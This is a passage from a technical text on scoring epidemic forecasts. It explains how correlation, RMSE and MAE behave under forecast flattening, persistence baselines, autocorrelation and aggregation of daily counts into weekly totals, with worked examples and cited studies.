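At a correlation of 0.95, flattening hardly matters. Below 0.5, a forecast with realistic swings has a higher RMSE than a flat line. The late forecast at the end of the last section did worse than the flat line because its correlation with the real wave was only 0.17, even though its swings were exactly the right size. Flattening it to minimise RMSE would give 183, 183, 200, 233 and 200 cases, which is nearly flat. Forecasts usually become less correlated with the outcome as the horizon grows, so a model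 trained on squared error should flatten its four-week forecasts more than its one-week forecasts.

AI weather models have had this problem too. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, studied GraphCast, a neural network trained on squared error. Its forecast of winter storm Eunice three and a half days ahead was too weak and too smooth. The researchers followed the network's temperature forecasts during training, for features about 400 km across. After a brief initial adjustment, the size of the forecast variations relative to the real ones closely tracked the correlation between the two, as the formula predicts. They then retrained GraphCast with a score that penalises wrong amplitude and poor correlation separately. The finest scale at which it produced realistic detail improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

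Restoring the swings in a forecast increases its squared error. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) compares ordinary least squares, which minimises squared error, with a regression that matches the variance of the data it is fitted to. On those data, the second method's predictions are a stretched version of the first's, with the same mean and the same correlation with the observations but a higher MSE. A forecaster who wants realistic peaks must therefore accept a somewhat worse RMSE, and correlation cannot distinguish the two kinds of forecast.

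Uncertainty about timing flattens waves in a different way. In *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) imagine an island whose epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. The epidemiologists simulate the epidemic with many start dates and summarise the simulations day by day. Judging by the summary, the peak would be 2,000 to 3,000 infections, but every simulation peaks above 4,000. On any given day most of the simulated waves are still to come or already over, so the typical value is low. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues also found the effect in projections of hospital admissions they helped make for Denmark. In one set of 500 simulations, 67% of the peaks were above the 75th percentile for their day.

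Scaling a forecast wave down leaves its correlation unchanged, but this kind of flattening also widens the wave, which does affect correlation, usually in the forecaster's favour. Suppose a wave is equally likely to be 100, 200, 400, 200, 100 and 100 cases or to come a week later, as 100, 100, 200, 400, 200 and 100. One forecaster always issues the average of the two, which is 100, 150, 300, 300, 150 and 100. Another picks one of the two at random. Over many such waves, the first has an RMSE of 65 and a correlation of 0.80, against 91 and 0.63 for the second. The averaged forecast scores better on both metrics, even though it peaks at 300 and every real wave peaks at 400.

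### Late forecasts of slow waves

The one-week delay sharply lowered the correlation in the five-week example because the counts doubled or halved every week. Most epidemics change more slowly, so a late forecast can still have a very high correlation.

An epidemic that rises and falls as a sine wave with a period of 20 weeks moves through 1/20 of a cycle, or 18 degrees, each week. A persistence forecast made $h$ weeks ahead is the same wave, $h$ weeks late. Over complete cycles, two sine waves of amplitude 1 that are an angle $\varphi$ apart have an average product of $\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\varphi$ and a variance of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ each, so their correlation is $\cos\varphi$. Persistence therefore scores $\cos(18°) = 0.95$ one week ahead. The table gives its correlation for this wave, a faster one and a slower one.

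| Period of the wave | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 0.81 | 0.31 | -0.81 |
| 20 weeks | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 52 weeks | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

A persistence forecast never predicts a turn. At every peak it predicts no change, and it starts to fall only after the real counts have fallen. Its correlation depends entirely on how slowly the epidemic changes. For a wave with an annual cycle, a forecast that lags by a month still has a correlation of 0.89.

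RMSE penalizes persistence more heavily than correlation does at longer horizons. With a 20-week period, the RMSE of persistence is 0.31 times the observed standard deviation one week ahead, but 1.18 times four weeks ahead, which is worse than a flat line at the observed mean. The correlation at four weeks is still positive, so the forecast would appear to have some value if it were judged by correlation alone.

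A correlation of 0.95 is therefore uninformative until the reader knows what persistence scored on the same weeks. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, turn this comparison into a formula for forecasts of solar power. The correlation of persistence at horizon $h$ is the autocorrelation of the observations, $\gamma(h)$, meaning their correlation with their own values $h$ steps earlier. After the best linear correction (multiplying by one constant and adding another), the RMSE of any forecast is $s_y\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. The percentage by which a model could reduce the RMSE of persistence, if both had been corrected, is therefore

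$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 - r^2}{1 - \gamma(h)^2}}$$

Near 1, small differences in correlation can correspond to useful differences in error. If persistence has a correlation of 0.95 and a model has 0.97, the formula gives an error about a fifth lower for the model.

### Shared trends and false significance

Any two series that rise over the same period will be correlated, whatever the reason. Suppose weekly deaths are 100, 200, 400 and 800, and a model forecasts 100, 150, 200 and 250. The correlation is 0.96, even though the model misses the exponential growth and predicts fewer than a third of the deaths in the fourth week.

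A shared season has the same effect. For their influenza model, Yang and colleagues chose the search terms most correlated with the CDC's figures up to March 2009. These included "basketball standings" and "march vacation", which have nothing to do with influenza but are popular at the same time of year. The model usually gave such terms no weight. A forecast that is low every summer and high every winter will also have a fairly high correlation over several years, even if it doesn't distinguish mild seasons from severe ones.

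Autocorrelation also makes large correlations between unrelated series, whether positive or negative, much more common by chance, though it doesn't raise the average correlation. Like the likelihood formulas in the last section, the usual significance test treats the weeks as independent and so overstates the evidence.

The standard correction replaces the number of weeks with an effective sample size, an idea that *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces to Bartlett in 1935. If $\rho_{\hat{y}}$ and $\rho_y$ are the correlations of each series with its own value one week earlier, the simplest version is

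$$T_{\text{eff}} = T \times \frac{1 - \rho_{\hat{y}}\,\rho_y}{1 + \rho_{\hat{y}}\,\rho_y}$$

When both series have an autocorrelation of 0.9, the variance of the estimated correlation is 9.53 times what it would be for independent data, according to *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022). At 0.95, it is 19.51 times as large. With autocorrelations of 0.9, 104 weeks of data are equivalent to about 11 independent weeks, and the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level rises from 0.19 to about 0.6.

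Even the corrected figure is rough, because the formula assumes that both series are stationary (their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time) and that their autocorrelation decays geometrically (*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, 2026). Epidemics alternate between quiet periods and waves, so they fit neither assumption well.

The test also compares the correlation with zero, which is rarely useful because persistence would usually pass at short horizons. A more useful test is whether one model beats another, allowing for the dependence between weeks. Yang and colleagues compared their model, ARGO, which combines search data with past influenza figures, with an autoregressive model that used only the previous three weeks' figures. They resampled the errors in blocks that averaged 52 weeks, so that neighbouring weeks mostly stayed together. The autoregressive model's mean squared error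 was 2.4 times as large as ARGO's, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 3.7. The interval is wide for more than six years of weekly data, but it excludes 1, so ARGO's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Correlating changes instead of levels

One remedy for the credit that late forecasts receive is to subtract the last known value before computing the correlation. For a forecast made $h$ weeks ahead, the last known value is $y_{t-h}$, and the evaluator computes

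$$\text{Corr}\left(\hat{y}_t - y_{t-h},\; y_t - y_{t-h}\right)$$

This correlation is between the changes the model predicted and the changes that happened. Persistence always predicts zero change, so its correlation is undefined and it gets no credit, even when the epidemic is moving slowly.

Yang and colleagues reported a "correlation of increment" for a similar purpose. They had noticed that the autoregressive model reacted late to changes in influenza activity "despite its seemingly good correlation". But they defined their measure differently, as

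$$\text{Corr}\left(\hat{y}_t - \hat{y}_{t-1},\; y_t - y_{t-1}\right)$$

This measure subtracts the model's own previous forecast rather than the last known value. For persistence one week ahead, $\hat{y}_t - \hat{y}_{t-1}$ is $y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}$, the previous week's change. Influenza that rose last week often rises again this week, so persistence still correlates positively with the observed changes. In the sine-wave epidemic, the weekly changes are a sine wave with the same period, so the correlation for persistence is again 0.95.

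Real data are noisier, so forecasts score lower on this measure. In the US data from 2009 to 2015, persistence had a correlation of 0.961 but a correlation of increment of 0.436. The autoregressive model had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.964, but its correlation of increment was only 0.385 because it reacted late. *Accurate Influenza Monitoring and Forecasting Using Novel Internet Data Streams* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2018) used the same formula for Boston, where persistence had a correlation of 0.922 and a correlation of increment of 0.291.

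At horizons beyond one week, the ARGO version is harder to interpret. The forecasts $\hat{y}_t$ and $\hat{y}_{t-1}$ come from two different runs of the model, the later of which had an extra week of data, and nobody issued the difference between them as a forecast. A hospital would, however, have read the predicted change from the last known value off the forecast on the day it came out.

*Combining Search, Social Media, and Traditional Data Sources to Improve Influenza Surveillance* (Santillana, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) used a cruder measure of movement, the hit rate, which is the percentage of weeks in which the forecast and observed series moved in the same direction, whatever the size of the change. The combined model beat each of its five data sources on correlation and RMSE for the current week, but one source, records from doctors' practices, had a better hit rate. Like the correlation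 of increment, the hit rate compares each forecast with the model's previous one, so a persistence forecast can score well on it during a long rise or fall.

Measures of change are still uncommon. A later paper in the ARGO line, *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking*, reports only RMSE, MAE and ordinary correlation.

Correlating changes from the last known value still doesn't measure the size of the predicted changes, so a model that predicts a tenth of every rise and fall scores 1. But an error in the level can now lower the score, because the value subtracted from each forecast is an observed one. Forecast A, scored one week ahead over weeks 2 to 5, gets 0.97 instead of 1.

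A more serious weakness is that both series include the last known value, so they are somewhat correlated automatically. If a reporting backlog inflates that value, the count will probably fall afterwards, and any model that ignores the spike will seem to have predicted the fall. Forecasting the long-run average every week also earns some credit, because counts above the average tend to come down eventually. In the sine-wave epidemic with a 20-week period, this flat forecast scores 0.16 one week ahead and 0.59 four weeks ahead. The measure therefore removes the credit for persistence but still rewards another trivial forecast. An evaluator who uses it at long horizons should also report the flat forecast's score.

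### When correlation is the right measure

Correlation is still useful when the evaluator wants to know about timing and shape. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of weather researchers, lists bias, association and accuracy as separate attributes of a good forecast, and gives correlation as a measure of association. A model with the right shape and the wrong level has often learned something true about the epidemic. For example, a model trained on hospitals that treat 60% of a state's patients might produce forecast A. Dividing forecast A by 0.6 would make it perfect, but even the best linear correction would leave B and C each with an RMSE of 44.7.

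Correlation also partly avoids the conflict between RMSE, which rewards forecasting the mean, and MAE, which rewards forecasting the median. Mayer and Yang compared 32,400 ways of forecasting the output of solar plants. The forecasts with the lowest RMSE cut RMSE by 36.1% relative to the baseline, and those with the lowest MAE cut it by 33.7%. When Mayer and Yang recalculated these reductions from correlation alone, they got 36.4% and 36.1%. The two sets therefore contained nearly the same information and differed mainly in scaling. But Mayer and Yang also found forecasts with high correlations and large biases, and they warn that correlation measures only what a forecast could achieve after correction.

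The correction has to be available in advance. For Google Flu Trends in 2012/13, the identity implies that the best linear correction would have cut the RMSE from 2.2 percentage points to about 0.5, assuming the persistence series had the same average and variance as the observations. But that correction depends on that season's data, so nobody could have applied it at the time.

Lu and colleagues ran a fairer test in Boston. They rescaled Google Flu Trends to local data from September 2010 to August 2012, then compared it with a persistence forecast on later seasons.

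| Season | Google: correlation | Persistence: correlation | Google: RMSE | Persistence: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012/13 | **0.974** | 0.912 | **0.352** | 0.481 |
| 2013/14 | 0.785 | **0.846** | 0.271 | **0.208** |
| 2014/15 | **0.921** | 0.868 | 0.284 | **0.280** |

In the first season, the higher correlation came with a clearly lower RMSE, so the old scaling was good enough. By the third season, Google still had the higher correlation but no longer the lower RMSE. By the identity, either Google's level or the size of its swings had become wrong. A modelling group that claims credit for shape should therefore fit the correction to earlier seasons and compute RMSE on later ones, as Lu and colleagues did. If the advantage disappears, the scale error was not stable enough to correct.

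## What summing days into weeks does to each metric

The examples so far started from weekly totals. Summing daily forecasts into weekly totals removes some errors and keeps others, so two forecasts can rank in a different order on weekly scores than on daily ones.

### Why evaluators use weeks

The main reason is that daily reporting slows at weekends. Germany's reported COVID-19 cases rose and fell in a weekly cycle, which *Data-driven prediction of COVID-19 cases in Germany for decision making* attributes mainly to weekend reporting delays, not to the spread of infection. The model in that paper, like Ma and Yang's, adjusts for the day of the week. Its seven factors, one for each day, must add up to 7, so they move cases between days but leave the weekly total essentially unchanged.

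Weekday factors can go out of date. Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, calculated the share of each week's cases that 13 US states reported on each day from March 2020 to February 2022. Overall, the share was lowest on Sundays and Mondays and highest on Thursdays and Fridays, because most states reported a day or two late. But the lowest day was Tuesday in the spring of 2020 and Saturday in the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22. A model that had learned one pattern would have put cases on the wrong days once the pattern changed. Weekly totals need no weekday correction, because each includes every day of the week once.

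Agencies also plan by the week. Nash and colleagues note that forecasts made on a Monday, from data up to Sunday, can guide that week's response. Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* that the Hub, which collected forecasts from more than 90 modelling teams, dropped daily death forecasts in July 2020 and kept the weekly ones.

Sometimes weekly totals are the only option because daily data are no longer published. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control stopped publishing daily COVID-19 data in December 2020, and *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) mentions a US pandemic-era programme that ended daily reporting in May 2024.

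Weekly totals correct for a reporting delay only if the late cases are still counted in the right week. The published data for Germany initially showed no new cases or deaths for Monday 12 October 2020, and a later update added 2,467 cases and 6 deaths. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, found that this was the only revision in their study that noticeably changed the weekly data, while the others changed only the daily figures. The figure for that Monday was wrong by 100%. Summing made the error much smaller relative to the total because the other six days were intact, but the weekly total was still missing the late cases.

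Summing daily forecasts into weeks also doesn't repair a poor fit to the daily data, because the model has already been fitted. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) compares models of daily COVID-19 cases in New Zealand in 2024 with and without weekday effects. It reports that the RMSE of the model without them was 5.4 times as high on the data used for fitting and 255 times as high on four-week projections. A few extremely high projections probably explain the second ratio, because a score for the whole forecast distribution was only 1.53 times as high.

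If a model extrapolates a Sunday dip in daily counts as though the epidemic were falling, its forecasts for the following days will all be too low, and their errors will add up in the weekly total. Bosse and colleagues suspected a similar problem in one of their own models, which extrapolated from daily counts. In January 2021 it predicted far too few cases in Germany and then far too many, which they attributed partly to irregular reporting around Christmas.

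### Which errors cancel

Suppose the daily errors in a week have bias $b$, variance $s^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between one day and another. The weekly error is the sum of the seven daily errors, so its mean is $7b$. Its variance consists of seven variances of $s^2$ plus 42 covariances (each of the seven days with each of the other six), which average $\rho s^2$. The expected squared weekly error is the squared mean plus the variance:

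$$E\left[\left(\sum_{d=1}^{7} e_d\right)^2\right] = 49b^2 + 7s^2(1 + 6\rho)$$

Every row of the next table has a daily RMSE of 10.

| Daily errors | Weekly RMSE |
|---|---|
| No bias, and errors cancel exactly within each week ($\rho = -1/6$) | 0 |
| No bias, independent from day to day ($\rho = 0$) | 26.5 |
| No bias, $\rho = 0.5$ | 52.9 |
| No bias, same error on all seven days ($\rho = 1$) | 70 |
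| Constant bias of 10 | 70 |

Summing seven days into a week multiplies RMSE by √7, or about 2.6, if the daily errors are independent and unbiased, but by 7 if the same error persists every day. A model with independent, unbiased errors could therefore have a daily RMSE of 26 and still have a lower weekly RMSE than a model that is 10 cases too low every day.

When daily counts are summed into weeks, errors about the reporting calendar mostly cancel, since a forecast that puts too many cases on Sunday usually puts too few on other days. Errors about the epidemic itself, such as underestimating growth, tend to persist from day to day and week to week, so they add up in the weekly total. Weekly scores therefore give more weight to errors about the epidemic, and less to errors about reporting, than daily scores do.

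Weekly scores also separate models more clearly when the data are noisy. Suppose daily reporting adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 cases, and two models have constant biases of 5 and 10 cases a day. Their daily RMSEs are 20.6 and 22.4, only 8% apart. Their weekly RMSEs are 63.4 and 87.7, 38% apart, because summing the days cancels some of the noise but none of the bias.

White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, observed a related effect when they scored the regularity of hospital admissions series from 0% (pure noise) to 100% (a single sine wave). The score for influenza admissions in Maryland rose as they summed over longer periods, then levelled off. They suggest that summing data over more days or a larger population improves the signal-to-noise ratio.

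For MAE, the same information gives only limits. The size of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the sizes, so the weekly error is never larger than the seven daily errors added up without their signs. It follows that weekly MAE is at most seven times daily MAE. There is a lower limit too, because bias always grows by exactly seven and MAE can never be smaller than the size of the bias:

$$7\,|b| \;\le\; \text{weekly MAE} \;\le\; 7 \times \text{daily MAE}$$

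Here $b$ is the bias over all the days scored. If a paper reports a daily MAE of 10 and a bias of -9, the weekly MAE must be between 63 and 70. If the bias were zero instead, the weekly MAE could be anywhere from 0 to 70. A paper that publishes daily MAE without the bias therefore gives readers little idea of the weekly MAE.

Weekly RMSE, like weekly MAE, can be at most seven times its daily value. MAE reaches this limit when all the errors within each week have the same sign, but RMSE reaches it only if they are also the same size.

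Timing errors can also cancel, but only near a turning point. Suppose the daily counts in the peak week are 70, 80, 90, 100, 90, 80 and 70, and a forecast has the right shape but runs one day late, at 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 90 and 80. The forecast is 10 too low on four days and 10 too high on three, so its weekly total is 570 against an actual 580, an error of only 10. In a week when cases rise by 10 every day, the same delay makes all seven daily forecasts 10 too low, and the weekly error is 70. A short delay may therefore have little effect on the weekly error in the peak week, but its daily errors add up in full while cases are rising or falling.

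### Two forecasts that change places

Suppose an outbreak lasts three weeks. In the first and third weeks, a health department reports 120 cases on each weekday and 50 on each weekend day. In the second week, both figures double. Forecast P gets the weekly totals right but spreads them evenly over the days. Forecast Q reproduces the weekday-weekend pattern but is 10% too low every day.

| | Weekday, weeks 1 and 3 | Weekend day, weeks 1 and 3 | Total, weeks 1 and 3 | Weekday, week 2 | Weekend day, week 2 | Total, week 2 |
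|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 120 | 50 | 700 | 240 | 100 | 1,400 |
| Forecast P | 100 | 100 | 700 | 200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Forecast Q | 108 | 45 | 630 | 216 | 90 | 1,260 |

The daily scores use all 21 days, and the weekly scores use the three totals.

| | Daily RMSE | Daily MAE | Daily correlation | Weekly RMSE | Weekly MAE | Weekly correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast P | 44.7 | 38.1 | 0.73 | **0** | **0** | 1.00 |
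| Forecast Q | **14.8** | **13.3** | **1.00** | 99.0 | 93.3 | 1.00 |

Scored by day, Q does better than P on all three metrics, and its RMSE is a third of P's. Scored by week, P is perfect and so beats Q on RMSE and MAE, but the two have the same correlation. In an ordinary week, P is 20 too low on five days and 50 too high on two, so its errors sum to zero. Q is too low on all seven days, so its weekly MAE is exactly seven times its daily MAE. Its weekly RMSE is only 6.7 times its daily RMSE because its errors are larger on weekdays than at weekends.

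P would still score better on weekly RMSE and MAE, and worse on both by day, even if all its forecasts were 9% too low.

Which forecast is better depends on why the counts fall at weekends. If they fall because offices are closed, P described the epidemic correctly, Q underestimated it, and the weekly scores rank them correctly. If the counts are hospital admissions and fewer patients really do arrive at weekends, a manager who plans shifts by the day would prefer Q. Its forecast is 12 patients too low on a weekday, while P's is 20 too low on a weekday and predicts twice as many weekend patients as arrive.

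### Why weekly correlations tend to be higher

Summing usually raises the correlation, even for a forecast that was already as good as it could be. Suppose the true level of an epidemic is constant within each week and varies between weeks with variance $v$. Daily reporting adds independent noise with the same variance. A perfect forecaster predicts the true level every day. The covariance between forecast and observation is $v$, the variance of the forecast is $v$ and the variance of the observations is $2v$, so the daily correlation is

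$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{v \times 2v}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

Over a week, the true level adds up to seven times its daily value, so its variance is $49v$. The variance of the summed noise is only $7v$. The weekly correlation is therefore

$$\frac{49v}{\sqrt{49v \times 56v}} = \sqrt{\frac{49}{56}} \approx 0.94$$

If the noise has $k$ times the variance of the true level, the best possible correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+k}$ for daily counts and $1/\sqrt{1+k/7}$ for weekly totals. A daily correlation of 0.71 in one paper and a weekly correlation of 0.94 in another may therefore reflect equally good forecasts. The gain depends on the noise being independent from day to day, so if a laboratory works slowly for a whole week, the effect on the count does not average out.

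Correlation can also fall when days become weeks. A forecast for the same three-week outbreak might predict 120 cases on every weekday and 50 on every weekend day. It would miss the doubling in week 2, but its daily correlation would be 0.65, entirely because the observed counts also drop every weekend. Summed by week, it predicts 700 cases every week, so its correlation is undefined. A shared weekend pattern inflates correlation within a month in the same way that a shared season can inflate it over several years, as the last section described.

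### Medians do not add up

A forecaster minimises expected RMSE by reporting the mean and expected MAE by reporting the median. The mean of a weekly total is the sum of the seven daily means, whether or not the days are independent. The median of a weekly total usually differs from the sum of the daily medians, so the daily forecasts that are best for MAE can add up to a poor weekly forecast.

Suppose a small county reports cases in batches. Each day it reports 10 cases with probability 0.4 and none with probability 0.6, independently of the other days. The daily count has a median of 0 and a mean of 4. The number of days with cases in a week follows a binomial distribution, so the weekly total has a median of 30 and a mean of 28. The table gives the expected scores for two forecasters who both know these probabilities.

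| Forecast for each day | Daily MAE | Daily RMSE | Weekly forecast | Weekly MAE | Weekly RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | **4.0** | 6.3 | 0 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 (the mean) | 4.8 | **4.9** | 28 | **10.5** | **13.0** |

The first forecaster has the lower daily MAE but predicts a week without cases, which has a probability of less than 3%. The first forecaster's weekly MAE is therefore almost three times the second's. Neither forecast quite minimizes expected weekly MAE. Forecasting the median of the weekly total, 30, would give an expected MAE of 10.1.

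Kolassa's commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) makes this point about sales forecasts, which retailers often need by the day for each shop and by the week for a region. Forecasts are "coherent" if the parts add up to the total. In the commentary's example, two skewed quantities each have a mean of 2 and a median of 1.68. The mean of their total is always 4, but the median of their total depends on how the two quantities are related, so it need not equal 3.36, the sum of their medians.

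| Correlation between the two quantities | Median of the total | Shortfall from adding the medians |
|---|---|---|
| -0.66 | 3.83 | 12% |
| 0 | 3.67 | 9% |
| 0.78 | 3.42 | 2% |

The shortfall nearly disappears when the two quantities rise and fall together. It should therefore be small for national epidemic forecasts, where most of the uncertainty is about how fast the epidemic is growing. If growth is faster than expected, all seven days will be high. In a small county, the daily counts are low and vary almost independently, so the shortfall is larger. The shortfall also grows with the number of quantities added. For seven independent days with the distribution in Kolassa's example, the medians add up to 11.7, but the median of the total is 13.7, a shortfall of 14%.

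Kolassa concludes that RMSE is the right measure for point forecasts that have to add up, and accepts MAE only if the forecast distributions are symmetric, which they are not for low daily counts. This advice doesn't address epidemic evaluators who intend to score only weekly totals. They don't need daily forecasts that add up, because they can ask forecasters for the weekly median directly. MAE becomes a problem when they instead collect daily medians, add them up themselves and compute MAE on the totals.

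Models that simulate many possible futures can avoid it too. The model used by Nash and colleagues produces 10,000 simulated epidemics for each 28-day forecast. With such output, a forecaster can add up the days within each simulation and then take the median of the 10,000 weekly totals. Adding up daily medians instead would bring the problem back.

The order of steps also matters for prediction intervals. In the small county, the 95th percentile for each day is 10 cases, which adds up to 70 over a week. But the 95th percentile of the weekly total is 50, because seven batches in one week are very unlikely. Adding up the ends of daily intervals usually gives a weekly interval that is too wide.

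### Averages, percentages and rolling totals

Some papers average the seven days instead of adding them. This divides RMSE, MAE and bias by 7 and leaves the correlation and the ranking of the models unchanged. The result can be mistaken for a daily score. Forecast Q has a daily RMSE of 14.8 and a weekly RMSE of 99.0 if the days are added, or 14.1 if they are averaged. Forecast P has a daily RMSE of 44.7 and a weekly RMSE of 0 either way.

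Daily percentages, such as those in CDC's target for emergency department visits, cannot be summed into a weekly percentage. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 visits on each weekday, of which 3% are for influenza, and 500 on each weekend day, of which 6% are. The seven percentages add up to 27%, which is meaningless, and average 3.9%, but the correct weekly figure is 3.5%, because 210 of the 6,000 visits are for influenza. A forecaster therefore has to either predict the number of visits each day as well or forecast the weekly percentage directly.

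The problem with rolling totals is harder to recognise. A seven-day total or average, recalculated every day, removes the weekend dips and still provides one value per day, but consecutive values share six of their seven days. Even if the daily counts were pure noise, neighbouring rolling totals would have a correlation of 6/7, or 0.86. Six of the seven days in tomorrow's total have already happened, so a persistence forecast will look excellent. A test on seven unseen days requires a forecast made at least seven days ahead. A centred average, which combines each day with the three before and the three after, also risks giving a model three days of future data if it is used as an input.

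Separate weekly totals avoid the overlap of rolling totals but leave far fewer points to score. *Spatio-temporal stochastic graph-based learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Sotomayor Valenzuela, Cramb and Wraith, 2026) turned 987 days of US COVID-19 data into 141 weekly values for each county. Rolling totals would have given 981. The test period, from December 2021 to October 2022, contains only about 42 separate weeks. In Chai and Draxler's simulations, described earlier, a stable RMSE required about 100 independent errors, or nearly two years of weekly data for a single place.

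Summing days into weeks leaves one-seventh as many errors, but loses less information than that suggests because daily errors within a week are correlated. For estimating a model's bias, seven errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$ carry as much information as $7/(1+6\rho)$ independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, that is 1.75 independent errors.

The loss of detail about timing may matter more. Sotomayor Valenzuela and colleagues report that the forecasts of all the models they compared ran one step behind the observations. Because their data were weekly, that step was a week rather than the single day it would be in daily data.

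Researchers disagree about whether forecasters lose anything when data are reported weekly instead of daily. White and León found that their regularity score dropped when they kept only one value per week instead of a rolling total for every day. They suggest that weekly reporting may hide information that could improve forecasts, but they could not check this against forecast accuracy because they did not know which models had used daily data.

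In a more direct test, Nash and colleagues summed the daily cases in their 13 states into weekly totals, estimated daily counts from those totals, and made forecasts from both the real and the estimated daily counts. The two sets of forecasts predicted weekly cases about equally well, except that real daily data had a small advantage in the first months of the pandemic. This is good evidence that weekly data are usually enough for weekly targets, but it comes from a single type of model, which estimates growth from the latest ten days and so already smooths out much of the daily detail.

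### Where the week begins and how much of it is known

The day on which a week starts can create or remove errors. CDC's weeks run from Sunday to Saturday. If a laboratory closes early on a Saturday and reports 300 cases on Sunday instead, one CDC week loses 300 cases and the next gains 300. An otherwise accurate forecast would then be 300 too high in the first week and 300 too low in the second. In weeks that run from Monday to Sunday, the delay would not change the weekly total. The boundary also affects the height of a sharp peak, since the seven highest days may fall in one week or be split between two. Two papers that use the same daily data but different weeks therefore score forecasts against different observations.

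A "one week ahead" forecast may cover days that have already happened. The German and Polish COVID-19 Forecast Hub used Sunday-to-Saturday weeks and collected forecasts based on data up to Monday, so the counts for Sunday and Monday were already available, as *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* points out. That left five days of the first week to predict. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* states that its one-week forecasts were really five days ahead and its two-week forecasts twelve.

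If the daily errors are independent and unbiased, knowing two of the week's seven days multiplies the weekly RMSE by roughly √(5/7), a 15% reduction. If the model has the same bias every day, the reduction is roughly 2/7, or 29%. A model that accepts only complete weeks of data doesn't get this benefit, so it may score worse than a daily model that is no better at predicting the future.

The US Forecast Hub grouped different lead times under one label. In an example from Cramer and colleagues, forecasts submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020 all counted as one week ahead for the week ending Saturday 17 October. The end of that week was 11 days away for a team that submitted on the Tuesday and five days away for a team that submitted on the Monday. A fair comparison would use forecasts made on the same day, or at least from data with the same cut-off date.

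Even when everybody submits at the same time, a weekly total combines days that are easy to forecast with days that are difficult. Suppose an outbreak stands at 100 cases a day and grows by 5% a day, and a model predicts no growth. It is 5 cases too low on the first day and 41 too low on the seventh. The weekly error is 155 cases, two thirds of which comes from the last three days. Another model could have the same weekly error because it started from the wrong level and was about 22 cases too low every day. A simple correction might fix the second model, but the first model's error will get much worse in the second week because it misses the growth.

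### The day on which the forecast is made

The weekday on which a forecast is made can affect its score even if the target week is defined carefully. When Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna tested their EpiBench prototype, they plotted one method's MAE separately for forecasts made on different days of the week. They found that the day could make a significant difference, both one and four weeks ahead. They checked this only for variations of their own model, but thought other models would probably behave the same way.

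Nash and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they started forecasts on every day of the week over two years. Across all 13 states, the starting day made only a marginal difference, but in North Dakota forecasts from daily data did consistently worse when they started on Fridays and Sundays, and during the Omicron wave Wednesday forecasts did best. These results are not directly comparable with those of EpiBench, which used MAE on the original counts. Nash and colleagues scored whole forecast distributions on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of the largest errors.

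How a model smooths its input probably explains part of the effect. Nash and colleagues used a ten-day window, which contains three days of the week twice and the other four once. Depending on the starting day, it can include two low-reporting periods or two peaks, and they suggest this may explain the variation they did find. A window of seven or 14 days would count every day of the week equally. Srivastava and colleagues also found that smoothing over 14 days instead of seven, with everything else unchanged, changed their model's error a lot.

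Two papers that test the same model may report different weekly errors if one uses forecasts made on Sundays and the other uses forecasts made on Wednesdays. An evaluator with daily data can check how much this matters by running every model from each of the seven starting days and seeing whether the same model scores best each time.

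## Combining scores across places, horizons and epidemic phases

Published evaluations often cover dozens of places and several horizons, then average the scores into one figure per model. RMSE and MAE are in deaths or cases per week, so their averages depend mainly on the places and weeks with the highest counts.

### Large places, busy weeks and long horizons

A model that is 20% too low everywhere misses by 200 deaths in a state with 1,000 a week and by 2 in a state with 10. The larger state contributes 100 times as much to a pooled MAE and 10,000 times as much to the sum of squares used to calculate a pooled RMSE.

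In practice, forecast errors grow almost as fast as the counts. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, examined a combined forecast of COVID-19 cases for 32 European locations, using a score that extends the absolute error to whole forecast distributions. In their fitted curve for two-week-ahead forecasts, the score rose about 7.5-fold when the predicted count rose tenfold.

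Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) defend this weighting in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. The weighting is reasonable if the score is meant to reflect the human consequences of an error, but less so for judging which model best captures epidemic dynamics, because a few large states then provide most of the evidence.

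The choice of places can also skew the average. If every state forecast is 20 deaths too low, a national forecast that adds up 50 states is 1,000 too low, and it counts as much in a pooled MAE as all the states together. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) therefore left national forecasts out of its averages. It usually left out the territories too, because their counts of zero or very few deaths are easy to predict. A model that covered them would have lowered its average error without being any better elsewhere.

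Bracher and colleagues note that scores at longer horizons can also dominate an average because they tend to vary more. They suggest looking at each horizon separately.

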